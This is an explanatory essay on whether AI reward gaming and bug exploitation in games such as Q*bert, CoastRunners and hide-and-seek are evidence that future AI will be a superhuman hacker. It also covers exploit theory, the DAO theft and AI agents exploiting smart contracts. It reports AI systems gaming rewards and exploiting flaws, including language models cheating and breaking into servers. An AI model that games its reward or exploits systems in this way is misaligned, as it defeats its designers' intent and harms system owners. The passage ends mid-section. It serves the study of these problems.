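# Exploiting bugs versus gaming a flawed reward as evidence about superhuman hackers

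## Reward gaming, bug exploitation and the argument about superhuman hackers

Reward gaming and bug exploitation are two ways an AI agent can earn a high score without doing the task its designer had in mind. In reward gaming, every part of the system works as designed, but the agent scores through behaviour the designer did not want. In bug exploitation, the agent reaches a state or produces an effect that the designer meant to be impossible. Most of the well-known cases come from video games and simulators, but writers on AI risk cite them as early evidence that very capable AI will find ways no defender has imagined to attack computer systems. People disagree about whether both kinds of case support that conclusion, only one does, or neither does.

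### Optimizers, rewards and environments

An optimizer is any process that searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given measure. In reinforcement learning, the best-known example in AI, an agent acts by trial and error, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brings the most total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Evolutionary algorithms are also optimizers. They make many slightly altered copies of an agent, score each copy, and build the next version from those that did best.

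The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. It can be a few lines of code or a model that has learned what to reward. The environment is the game, simulator or computer system in which the agent acts, including the rules that determine what each action does. The optimizer works only from the score, so it has no information about why the designer chose that score or which permitted actions the designer would object to.

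This leaves room for two sorts of mistake. The designer may reward the wrong thing, or the environment may have a bug, meaning that its implemented rules (what its code does) differ from its intended rules (what the designer meant it to do). Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two by the repair usually needed, which is a new reward function for a badly chosen reward and a corrected environment for a bug. They also warn that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

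The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides a clear example of reward gaming. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But the game also awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three of them each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. No code malfunctioned, since the game's makers meant the targets to reappear and give points. The error was using the score as a proxy for winning.

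### Two strange ways to score in Q\*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), a study from the University of Freiburg, is useful because one evolutionary algorithm, playing one game with one reward, found two odd strategies. The researchers wanted to show that a very simple algorithm from the 1970s could match newer methods at Atari games, and were not looking for bugs.

One of their eight games was the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert. The player hops a small creature around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on, while enemies chase it. The cartridge's manual, Parker Brothers' *Q\*bert* (1983), gives the intended rules. Each cube changed to the right colour earns 25 points. Completing the pyramid earns 3,100 more and brings up a new one. The player loses a life by hopping off the edge. The most dangerous enemy is a snake, Coily. The player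 can get rid of him only by escaping on a flying disc to lure him over the edge, which earns 500 points.

The agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. It took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and put out a joystick movement. In each round of the search, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the parameters of each copy, and let each copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by score and moved the network towards the best 50:

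new parameters = old parameters + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise that produced the top-scoring copy, ε₂ the noise that produced the runner-up, and so on. σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w shrink as the rank gets worse. Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor kept testing the current network while the other 399 handled two copies each, for a total of 798. The researchers let a game continue after the agent lost a life, so that the search could find strategies spanning several lives, and they cut every game off at 25,000 steps.

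In the first odd strategy, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the pyramid. It waits until the enemy is right beside it and jumps off the edge, and the enemy follows and dies. As Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe it, the agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points to regain it, so the agent can keep repeating the cycle. On that description, this is reward gaming. The game awards points for killing enemies and extra lives for points, and the agent combines the two to keep scoring. A designer might want different scoring, but the agent has done nothing that should be impossible in the game.

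The other strategy breaks the game's intended rules. The agent completes the first pyramid and then hops about, seemingly at random. The game should then move on to the next pyramid, but instead the cubes start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million points before the cut-off ends the game. The researchers wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us". Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the code of the Atari version. A completed pyramid is meant to give its bonus once and then disappear, but this one kept adding points. This is bug exploitation because the agent had put the game into a state that its designers meant to rule out.

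The researchers trained three networks on Q\*bert with these settings and tested each in 30 games, varying the start slightly by making the agent stand idle for up to 30 actions. The best network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The spread is so large because the network failed to set off the bug in 22 of its 30 games and scored low in them. Eight games at around 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would produce almost exactly the published figures, so the average probably doesn't resemble the score of any real game. The other two networks averaged about 16,673 and 5,137. Only one training run in three therefore found the enormous score, and the resulting network could reach it in only about a quarter of its games.

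### What players knew about the cartridge

The contrast between a scoring loophole and a bug probably does not hold, because the supposed loophole also seems to be a bug. According to the manual, players earn extra lives by completing rounds (one after the first five, then one for every four), not by scoring points. The agent never completed a round during its cycle, so it cannot have earned its lives back the way the researchers thought. The hobbyist site Atari Compendium offers a better explanation. It lists a bug in which a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid with Coily close behind does not lose a life, and it credits the Freiburg group with a variant one cube further down. In a 2018 forum thread, mckafka99's *Qbert infinite points*, a long-time player also describes the jump and says that the death "won't count against you".

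If the hobbyists are right, both strategies exploit bugs, and the researchers who watched the first one mistook a fault in the code for a rule of the game. That mistake is easy to make when the result looks orderly. CoastRunners is therefore the safer example of reward gaming. Road Runner is a better candidate for a game in which an agent benefits from its own death without any obvious glitch. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment in Road Runner because they then replay part of Level 1, where they score more easily than on Level 2.

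The same hobbyists partly explained the blinking cubes. In March 2018 one player reproduced the effect on a real console, so the fault is in the game and not, as some had suspected, in the emulator, the program that imitates an Atari console on a modern computer. The fault depends on timing. According to Atari Compendium, the player has to pause slightly before the first jump after completing the pyramid; without the pause, the next round soon begins as normal. That sensitivity may be why the network failed so often when the researchers varied its start. In 2020 a player in another thread, LS650's *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), proposed that Coily ends up in a row that should not exist, and that his position then keeps overwriting the neighbouring piece of memory, which holds the countdown for the end-of-level bonus. On this theory, which the player had not tested, the countdown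 never reaches zero, so the level never ends.

The BBC overstated the algorithm's achievement when it reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. Players already knew the jump with Coily close behind, and two remembered having seen the blinking cubes before. One of the two had set them off often enough to be sure that the game had a bug, but could never do it on purpose and had not noticed the extra points. The search added a sequence of moves that other people could study and repeat.

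### From game scores to hacking

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break one of a system's guarantees, such as that only a mailbox's owner can read it. A security exploit is the input or series of actions that breaks the guarantee. A hardened target is software that engineers have designed, tested and patched against deliberate attack. Hardened targets matter here because breaking into neglected software doesn't require a superhuman AI.

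The argument for which people cite cases like Q\*bert runs as follows:

1. Optimizers find flaws that the designers of a system missed.
2. Stronger optimizers find more of them, including flaws that weaker optimizers passed over.
3. Systems that we think secure also contain flaws, and the same kind of search, made strong enough, can reach them.
4. Therefore a superhuman optimizer will find attacks on systems that we think secure, including attacks that no defender has imagined.

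Optimizers clearly find flaws that designers missed, and researchers keep reporting new cases. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in another old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. If the player jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key reappears after a while, so an agent can repeat this indefinitely.

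There is less evidence that stronger optimizers find more exploits. Dharna and colleagues defend the claim with a case from NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to reach a character known as the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic mould on the first level and wait until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which the reward function counted as success. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers who trained the agent suspected that their method searched better. The Q\*bert experiment gives mixed evidence. At an earlier checkpoint, after at most about a fifth of the search, none of the three networks averaged more than 8,000 points, so finding the bug did take more searching. But a newer and more complex algorithm, given the same 10 hours on the same processors, never averaged above 12,775. The cruder optimizer was the one that found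 the bug, though with only three runs each, the difference may well be due to luck.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces a progression in current AI models from simple exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but calls the results mixed on whether they also cheat more often.

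The argument depends most on the step from games to secure systems. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) starts from simulated agents, such as a footballer that kicks the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper has to leave the goal to throw it back in, and predicts that AI will go on to find vulnerabilities in tax codes, financial markets and political systems. Yet Schneier also says that this kind of search needs three things: rules that a computer can process, a stated goal, and feedback on progress. Games supply all three, which is why most of the examples come from them, and Schneier regards the ambiguity of most other systems as a defence for the near term. Software meets the first condition better than politics does, but feedback is harder to get. The Q\*bert agent's score rose with every cube, while someone probing a hardened target may get no feedback until the attack works.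 Even if the conclusion is true, attackers would not necessarily benefit more than defenders, who can run the same search and patch what it finds before they release a system. Schneier expects that to favour the defence in the long run, after a dangerous transition.

There are three competing views of this argument. The first is that only bug exploitation supports it, because a hacker also makes a system do what its designers had ruled out, whereas an agent that games its reward shows only that somebody chose the wrong goal. The second is that both show the same ability to search for and find whatever scores well, regardless of where the designer's mistake lies. The third, more sceptical view is that neither is much evidence about attacks on well-built systems, since nobody built Q\*bert or CoastRunners to withstand an attacker.

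## The view that only bug exploitation resembles hacking

Farrow (2011) writes in *Musings* that an attacker wants software to do something it was "neither designed nor written to do". People who think only bug exploitation is evidence about future hackers start from a definition like this. An agent that forces a ramp through a solid wall fits the definition, but the CoastRunners boat doesn't, because the game's makers designed and wrote the game to give points for hitting targets, which is how the boat scored.

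### The machine the programmer had in mind

In *Exploit Programming*, the security researchers Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) give a more exact account of what an attacker does. They argue that an exploit is a program made of carefully chosen input. It runs on a computer that nobody knew was there, built from the target's own parts, which they call a "weird machine". The attacker need not bring any code, because the input can make the target's existing routines do all the copying and overwriting, in an order the programmer never planned. To build an exploit, someone finds a place where input can alter the target's internal state, reduces the effect to a few dependable operations, and then strings those operations together. Bratus and colleagues compare the result to a mathematical proof, since a working exploit shows that the target can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

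Dullien turns this into definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a set of states and a rule for moving between them when an input arrives. The programmer only has a general-purpose computer to run it on, so they write software that imitates the intended machine. Some arrangements of the computer's memory represent states of the intended machine. Others occur briefly while the software moves from one such state to the next. Any other arrangement is a weird state, which the computer usually enters because of a bug. Dullien introduces the intended machine because nobody can say what counts as a flaw without some idea of what the flawless version would have done.

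A program in a weird state often keeps running. It applies its normal operations to contents that no longer make sense, and every new input changes those contents again. If an attacker can work out what the changes will be, each input becomes an instruction. Dullien therefore divides exploitation into three parts:

1. Setup: the attacker steers the program into a suitable ordinary state.
2. Instantiation: the attacker uses the bug to enter a weird state.
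3. Programming: the attacker sends further inputs until a security property fails.

A security property is a guarantee in the specification of the intended machine, for example, that nobody can read a secret without its password. Many malfunctions break no such guarantee, and Dullien does not count them as exploits.

### One wrong bit in a password server

Dullien illustrates the definitions with a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret back, and the server then deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. The guarantee is that an attacker can do no better than guess. After n messages to the server, this means:

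P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ n / 2³²

Dullien models a memory-corruption bug by letting the attacker pause the server once, flip a single bit in its main memory and resume it. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the programmer stored the pairs.

Suppose that the server keeps them in a linked list. Each record takes up three neighbouring cells of memory, which hold a password, a secret and a link giving the position of the next record. The attack then goes like this:

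1. The attacker stores and withdraws pairs until one of the attacker's own records lies just before the victim's in memory, and another of the attacker's records links to it.
2. The attacker flips the last bit of that link, so that it points one cell too far along. The server now misreads the record it points to. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, the link for a secret, and the victim's password, in the cell after that, for a link.
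3. The attacker sends the misread secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match, prints the wrong cell and deletes the "record". Deleting a record includes writing a memory position into its link cell, which in this case holds the victim's password.
4. The victim's password is now a number that the attacker can predict (12 in Dullien's example). The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

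Here the server performed only operations that the programmer had written, in their normal order. The attacker got the secret by knowing what the server's deletion routine would do to a record that began in the wrong place, since the flipped bit did not reveal anything by itself.

Dullien also describes a second version of the server, which keeps passwords and secrets in a plain table without links. Flipping a bit there can do little more than alter one password or one secret. Dullien proves that whatever an attacker can gain by flipping a bit, an attacker without this power can also gain with at most 10,000 extra steps. Both versions imitate the same intended machine and are subject to the same kind of corruption, but only the first is exploitable.

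### Hide-and-seek

The best-known agents that seem to do something similar come from an OpenAI experiment. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, but no part of the reward depended directly on what they did with the boxes or ramps.

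The teams learned by playing against each other, and each new strategy led the other side to find a counter. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were pushing ramps up against the shelters and jumping in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. The researchers thought the contest would end there. But at around 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the hiders responded at 458 million games by locking the boxes as well.

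Surfing works because of how the researchers implemented movement. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it isn't touching the ground. On the floor, this is a reasonable approximation of walking. But an agent standing on a box can grab it and apply the force, which moves the box along with the agent. A person standing on a real box couldn't move it this way.

The hiders found a different trick, which is not among the six stages that Baker and colleagues dated. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This exploited how MuJoCo, the game's physics engine, handled contact between objects.

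The ramp trick fits the first half of Dullien's account well. The intended machine is a small world where solid objects stop each other. The hider sets up the exploit by bringing the ramp to the corner at the correct angle. The weird state is a ramp outside the arena, which no series of intended moves could produce. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, so the designers had clearly relied on objects staying solid.

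Box surfing follows the steps of an exploit more closely, but it is less clearly a bug. The seeker sets up the situation by bringing the box to the ramp, enters an odd state by moving the box while standing on it, and then steers to its destination. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator. But by Baker and colleagues' own explanation, MuJoCo correctly applied the movement rule, and the mistake was in the rule. Quanta Magazine also notes that nothing prohibited the agents from climbing on boxes. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies" in their environment that agents exploited. That seems about right, because they meant to build a roughly physical world, where nobody could surf on a box. In Farrow's terms, the software was written, but not designed, to allow surfing.

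### A crash in a tic-tac-toe tournament

Another case looks more like an attack because one program brings down another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 1997 graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For their final project, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. Most submitted conventional programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The network gave its moves as coordinates, using an encoding that allowed extremely large numbers.

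Evolution produced a strategy that won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match. If a program stores every square of a rectangular board, a move a million squares across and a million squares up requires it to store a trillion squares.

Here the intended machine is the opponent the other student had in mind, which accepts any move on an endless board and then replies. The actual program behaved like that machine only while the pieces stayed close together, and a single distant move made it fail. Every square exists on an infinite board, so the evolved player was arguably within the rules of tic-tac-toe, although Lehman and colleagues call these distant moves non-existent. The case fits the remark by Bratus and colleagues that successful exploitation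 always shows that somebody made a wrong assumption about what the system would compute, since the students had assumed that nobody would play that far away.

The rest of Dullien's account fits less well. The evolved player needed no setup, since it made the move at the start, and there was nothing left to steer once the opponent had crashed. Bratus and colleagues do count a crash that an attacker can reliably cause as an unforeseen computation, alongside corrupting data and taking full control, but a crash is the least of the three.

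Lehman and colleagues group this story with several others as "unintended debugging," a label that gives the view some of its best support. In another of these stories, also from 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Overflows like this are a familiar source of vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The experiment also helped start a line of research that deliberately uses evolutionary search to test programs for bugs.

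### A failed barrier and a missing one

The CoastRunners agent also surprised its makers, but it exploited no bug in the game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course, so the agent could beat human players' scores by 20 percent by circling in the lagoon. Targets reappear, boats can turn round, and collisions with other boats are ordinary events in the game. In Dullien's terms, the game never entered a state outside its intended machine, so the agent had no weird machine to program.

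The mistake was in the arithmetic of the score. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus given along the way to make a hard task easier to learn. Such bonuses can change which behaviour scores best, unless they take a particular form, called potential-based. In its simplest version, the designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), for example the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for the change:

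bonus for moving from s to s′ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If an agent loses on the way back whatever reward it gained on the way out, a full lap earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap and never took any away, so circling forever scored more than finishing the race.

The remedies OpenAI suggested have just as little to do with computer security. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its behaviour, or it could learn from many similar games that the aim of a race is to finish. All three would give the agent a better goal without changing the game's code. By contrast, someone who maintains a physics engine could treat the ramp trick as a bug report.

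The central claim of this view is that exploiting a bug shows that a barrier somebody put up has failed, while gaming a reward shows at most that nobody put one up. Security engineers already know that people and programs will do what nothing prevents them from doing. They want to know whether a barrier will hold, and the CoastRunners agent never tried to get past one.

Suppose no amount of search could ever break into well-built software. Agents would still circle lagoons for points, because doing so only requires a badly chosen score. If we would expect the same behaviour whether or not superhuman hackers are possible, then seeing it should not change our minds about them. A ramp going through a wall is at least slightly different, because we would expect it more if the systems we build tend to have gaps that a search can find.

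This distinction depends on whether there is a barrier to get past, as an earlier version of hide-and-seek shows. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena originally had no edges, and the hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then put up outer walls and added the penalty for straying as a further precaution. Before that change, an agent could run away without breaking anything, but afterwards it could escape only by getting past a barrier. The ramps seem to have gone through those outer walls. If so, the hiders got past a barrier that the researchers had put up in response to an earlier trick, which is closer to security work than anything in CoastRunners.

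The example also shows a drawback of the view. Whether running away counts as evidence about hacking depends on what the researchers had built, not on the agent, which learned the same way before and after. Supporters can accept this because they are asking whether barriers hold against search, which we can learn only where there are barriers. The distinction matters less to someone more interested in what the agent can do, especially since some real attacks break no code.

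### What the agents' tricks leave out

The comparison with hacking also depends on whether the agents broke a security property, as Dullien's definition of an exploit requires. None of these environments had one. The designers of hide-and-seek wanted their walls to hold because they wanted to train the agents usefully, not because they had anything to protect from them. As Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers use physics simulations partly because they run much faster than real time, and such simulations rarely match the real world exactly. Small errors in contact between objects are therefore unsurprising. The students in Austin were writing coursework and had little reason to protect their programs from an opponent trying to use up their memory, and Q\*bert's programmers had no attackers to worry about.

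The hiders in hide-and-seek were defending a position in a game, though their contest with the seekers resembled the cycle in which attackers find a way in and defenders patch it. The hiders built a shelter, and the seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders removed the ramps, the seekers surfed in on boxes, and the hiders then locked the boxes. None of this was a security failure, because the rules never guaranteed that a shelter would keep the seekers out. Climbing in by ramp was a legitimate move, like scoring a goal, and the researchers were pleased to see it.

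The agents also did little with their bugs after finding them. Dullien (2011) notes in the slides for a talk, *Exploitation and state machines*, that once an attacker has corrupted a program's memory, most further steps crash it. Attackers spend much of their time arranging the starting state to avoid this. Entering a weird state without knowing how to use it therefore usually causes a crash. The tic-tac-toe player won because the tournament happened to treat a crash as a defeat. Against the password server, a crash would have shut the server down and left the secret unread.

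Box surfing is the best candidate for steering, because the seeker rides the box across the arena to a particular place. But this steering is easy, since the agent uses the same controls as on the ground and the box moves in the direction it pushes. The attacker in Dullien's example had to work out how a deletion routine would treat three cells that did not belong together, and prepare the memory in advance so that the right cell would be overwritten. Hide-and-seek did not require agents to understand the system in this way. The seekers needed hundreds of millions of games, with a score at every step once they could move, to find a trick that a person could explain in a sentence. Such blind search may be of little use against a target that gives no reward for partial progress.

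It is awkward for the view that neither case combines its two best features, a clear barrier and purposeful use of what lay beyond it. The ramp went through something the designers had certainly meant to be solid, but the hiders did nothing further once the ramp was gone. The surfing seekers did go on to steer, but the barrier they got past was only an assumption about how movement works.

How much this matters depends on which part of an exploit is hard, and Dullien's work supports both sides. The table version of the password server shows that someone can corrupt a program and still gain nothing, so evidence that optimizers stumble into weird states doesn't show that they can exploit them. But Dullien also thinks that such programs are rare, because complexity favours the attacker, and that most corrupted programs turn out to be exploitable given enough time to prepare. Many experts dismissed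 particular flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and even random bit flips caused by faulty hardware, as useless to attackers until somebody built a working exploit. If Dullien is right, a search that reliably gets complex software into weird states has already done something dangerous, even if a person has to build the exploit.

The view is therefore more convincing about CoastRunners than about hide-and-seek. It gives a good reason to leave the boat out of an argument about hacking. Its claim that exploiting bugs resembles hacking has to be narrower, because the agents show how an exploit begins but little of what follows. That limit applies to these older agents, which learned a single game from its score, and not to AI in general. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes language models that chained several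 vulnerabilities to get into another company's servers.

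## The view that both kinds show the same ability

The CoastRunners boat and the hide-and-seek ramp look more alike under a broader definition of hacking. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), by the computer security writer Bruce Schneier, defines a hack as "something that a system allows, but that is unintended and unanticipated by its designers", and adds that it subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. Under this definition, hackers follow the rules but defeat their purpose, so it makes no difference whether the designer's mistake was in the code or in the goal. People who take this view count reward gaming and bug exploitation as signs of the same ability to find what a system permits but its designers did not expect.

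### Loopholes in laws and rewards

Schneier applies the definition well beyond computers. A tax code resembles a program because it takes in financial information and produces the amount owed, and it can also have bugs. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families got unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability, because companies could exploit the combination of several countries' laws to shift profits to tax havens through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries. Under Schneier's definition, these companies were hacking, as were the attackers who broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in its web software. Schneier also counts high-frequency trading as a hack, because the people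 who designed early markets did not foresee trading at computer speed.

The idea carries over to optimizers because of the information they work with. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …], with each next state drawn from P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is a state, a is an action, r is the reward function as written, and P is the environment's rules as implemented. The designer also intended a reward r\* and rules P\*, but neither appears in the formula. Reward gaming is possible where r differs from r\*, and bug exploitation where P differs from P\*. The agent cannot observe either difference, so a lagoon full of reappearing targets and a wall with a gap in it both serve only as ways to raise J.

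This shows that the search procedure is the same, but supporters of the view need more than that. Some flaws are much harder to reach than others, so an optimizer that reliably finds the easy ones may never find the hard ones. In CoastRunners, the boat got points for every target it hit, whereas only one of the three networks trained on Q\*bert found the blinking cubes.

### Schneier's examples

Schneier illustrates the argument with machines that found unexpected solutions, including the footballer mentioned earlier.

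| Setting | What the designer rewarded | What the agent did | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football simulation | Scoring against a goalkeeper | Kicked the ball out of play to draw the goalkeeper away | Legitimate strategy, or mild gaming |
| Block stacking | The height of one block's bottom face | Turned the block upside down | Reward gaming |
| Creature that could alter its own body | Crossing a distant finish line | Grew very tall and fell over the line | Reward gaming |
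| Robot vacuum cleaner | Not hitting its bumper sensors | Drove backwards, since it had no sensors at the back | Reward gaming |
| Driverless car | Keeping up a high speed | Spun in circles | Reward gaming |
| The video game Breakout | The game's score | Tunnelled through the bricks and bounced the ball off the back wall | Legitimate strategy |

None of these agents broke any code, and the Breakout agent did nothing its designers would have minded, since tunnelling is a good way to play the game.

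Schneier nevertheless predicts, for separate reasons, that AI will become very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Reading code line by line is tedious work that suits a machine, and programs had already begun to compete at hacking. In 2016 DARPA, the US military research agency, held a contest in which seven finalist programs had ten hours to attack each other's software and patch their own. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against human teams, but Schneier guessed that AI would routinely beat such teams within a decade.

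Schneier also distinguishes AI that someone instructs to hack, such as Mayhem, from AI that hacks inadvertently while pursuing another goal, such as the vacuum cleaner. No system in the essay does both, so his examples don't establish that the same ability produces both kinds of hacking.

### Attacks that break no code

Better support comes from ordinary computer security, where many attacks never make a program malfunction. Some exploit a design flaw, where the program works as designed but the design allows the attack. For example, a financial program might trust a market price that a trader can briefly distort. Other attacks exploit a business-logic flaw, where the program performs a normal operation that this particular application should have refused. Even software mathematically proven correct can have such flaws if its specification omits the relevant rule.

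Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, distinguish business-logic flaws from two more familiar kinds of vulnerability. Low-level flaws involve things like memory, and generic application flaws involve shared components such as databases and file systems. Tools can often recognise both by a suspicious pattern in the code or a crash. Business-logic flaws lack these signs because they depend on what a particular application's users should be allowed to do.

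Their main example is Graylog, a program organisations use to manage computer logs. An ordinary user may create an access token, which works like a password, but only for their own account. Each request names the account that will own the token. The flawed versions checked whether the requester was allowed to create tokens, but not whether they were allowed to create one for that account. An attacker could therefore log in normally, look up an administrator's public user ID, and request a token in the administrator's name. Graylog would respond as it does to a proper request, and the attacker would have the administrator's powers.

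This is still bug exploitation, because Graylog's developers meant it to be impossible. But unlike the attacker on Dullien's password server, this attacker corrupts nothing and has no strange machine to program. The attacker only has to notice that a permitted request has a consequence nobody wanted. The attack is therefore much closer to what the CoastRunners agent found than one would expect from the narrower view of hacking.

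### The DAO

A famous theft in 2016 shows how much an attacker can gain from code that runs as written. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out automatically. Members could leave by "splitting" their share off into a new child fund. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traces the attack through the contract's code:

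1. The attacker asks to split, using another smart contract as the member's account.
2. The DAO calculates the member's share and moves it to the child fund.
3. The DAO then pays out any reward due to the member, which sends a message to the attacker's contract.
4. The attacker's contract responds to the message by asking to split again.
5. The DAO has not yet set the member's balance to zero, so it moves the same share a second time, and the cycle continues.

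The amount moved at each split is:

amount = member's balance × split balance / token supply

The split balance and token supply are fixed for a given split, and the member's balance stays the same until the chain of requests ends, so after n requests the attacker has moved n times the proper share. Fortune (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account, and puts the loss at roughly $60 million. According to Daian, the DAO's creators already knew about this programming pattern and had fixed it in a planned update.

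On the day of the attack, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attack affected only the DAO and that Ethereum, the blockchain it ran on, was safe. Ethereum was carrying out the contract correctly. In July, Ethereum's developers reversed the theft by rewriting the blockchain's records, with the agreement of most of the people who ran its servers. Opponents replied that on a blockchain "code is law" (Fortune, 2016). If that is right, the attacker used the fund as its rules allowed, and there was no theft to reverse.

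The DAO case makes it hard to say that real hacking starts only where a program stops following its instructions. People who think only bug exploitation resembles hacking can still argue that the case fits their view. The designers clearly meant members to withdraw their share only once, and the DAO accepted a new request while it was still halfway between two intended states, which is close to Dullien's account of how exploits begin.

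The DAO was typical of attacked smart contracts in that its flaw was not memory corruption. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, sorted 541 real attacks by underlying cause. Accounting errors made up 32 percent, price manipulation 23 percent, missing access controls 18 percent, unchecked inputs 17 percent, and reentrancy, the DAO's flaw, 9 percent. None of these five categories is memory corruption.

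### AI agents that exploit smart contracts

Smart contracts are unusually good targets for an optimizer. Their rules are written in code, the goal is money, and an agent can check its balance to see whether an attack worked. For much the same reasons, Schneier expected AI to find its first new hacks in financial systems.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 405 contracts that attackers had exploited. An AI agent had an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write a working attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain. It succeeded if its balance rose by at least 0.1 of a coin. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts. To reduce the chance that a model had read about the attacks, the researchers also looked at contracts attacked after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts.

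They then gave two other models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of them, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476.

In one of the vulnerable contracts, a function meant to estimate a user's rewards also credited them, because the programmer had forgotten to mark it as read-only. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the resulting tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for a beneficiary, but if nobody had named one, anyone could supply their own address and take the money. A real attacker exploited this flaw four days after the agent found it. Both contracts, like the DAO, ran as their code was written.

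These results show that AI can find unexpected uses of working code without anyone pointing out the flaw. They are weaker evidence about whether the CoastRunners agent had an early form of the same ability. The newer agents had learned from huge amounts of text and code and were instructed to steal, while the CoastRunners agent had only a score. Xiao and colleagues argue that exploiting contracts and exploiting other software draw on similar skills, such as tracing the order in which code runs. But both are software attacks, so this similarity doesn't show whether either has much to do with gaming a reward.

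### SocioHack

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried to connect reward gaming to loopholes in real rules. Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two are based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed, but leave out those fixes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes into invented worlds.

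A language model reads the regulations and the scoring scheme, and writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and calculates a score. The model in training sees neither the list nor the rules for the effects. Its reward is:

reward = η + q for a valid plan, and 0 for an invalid one

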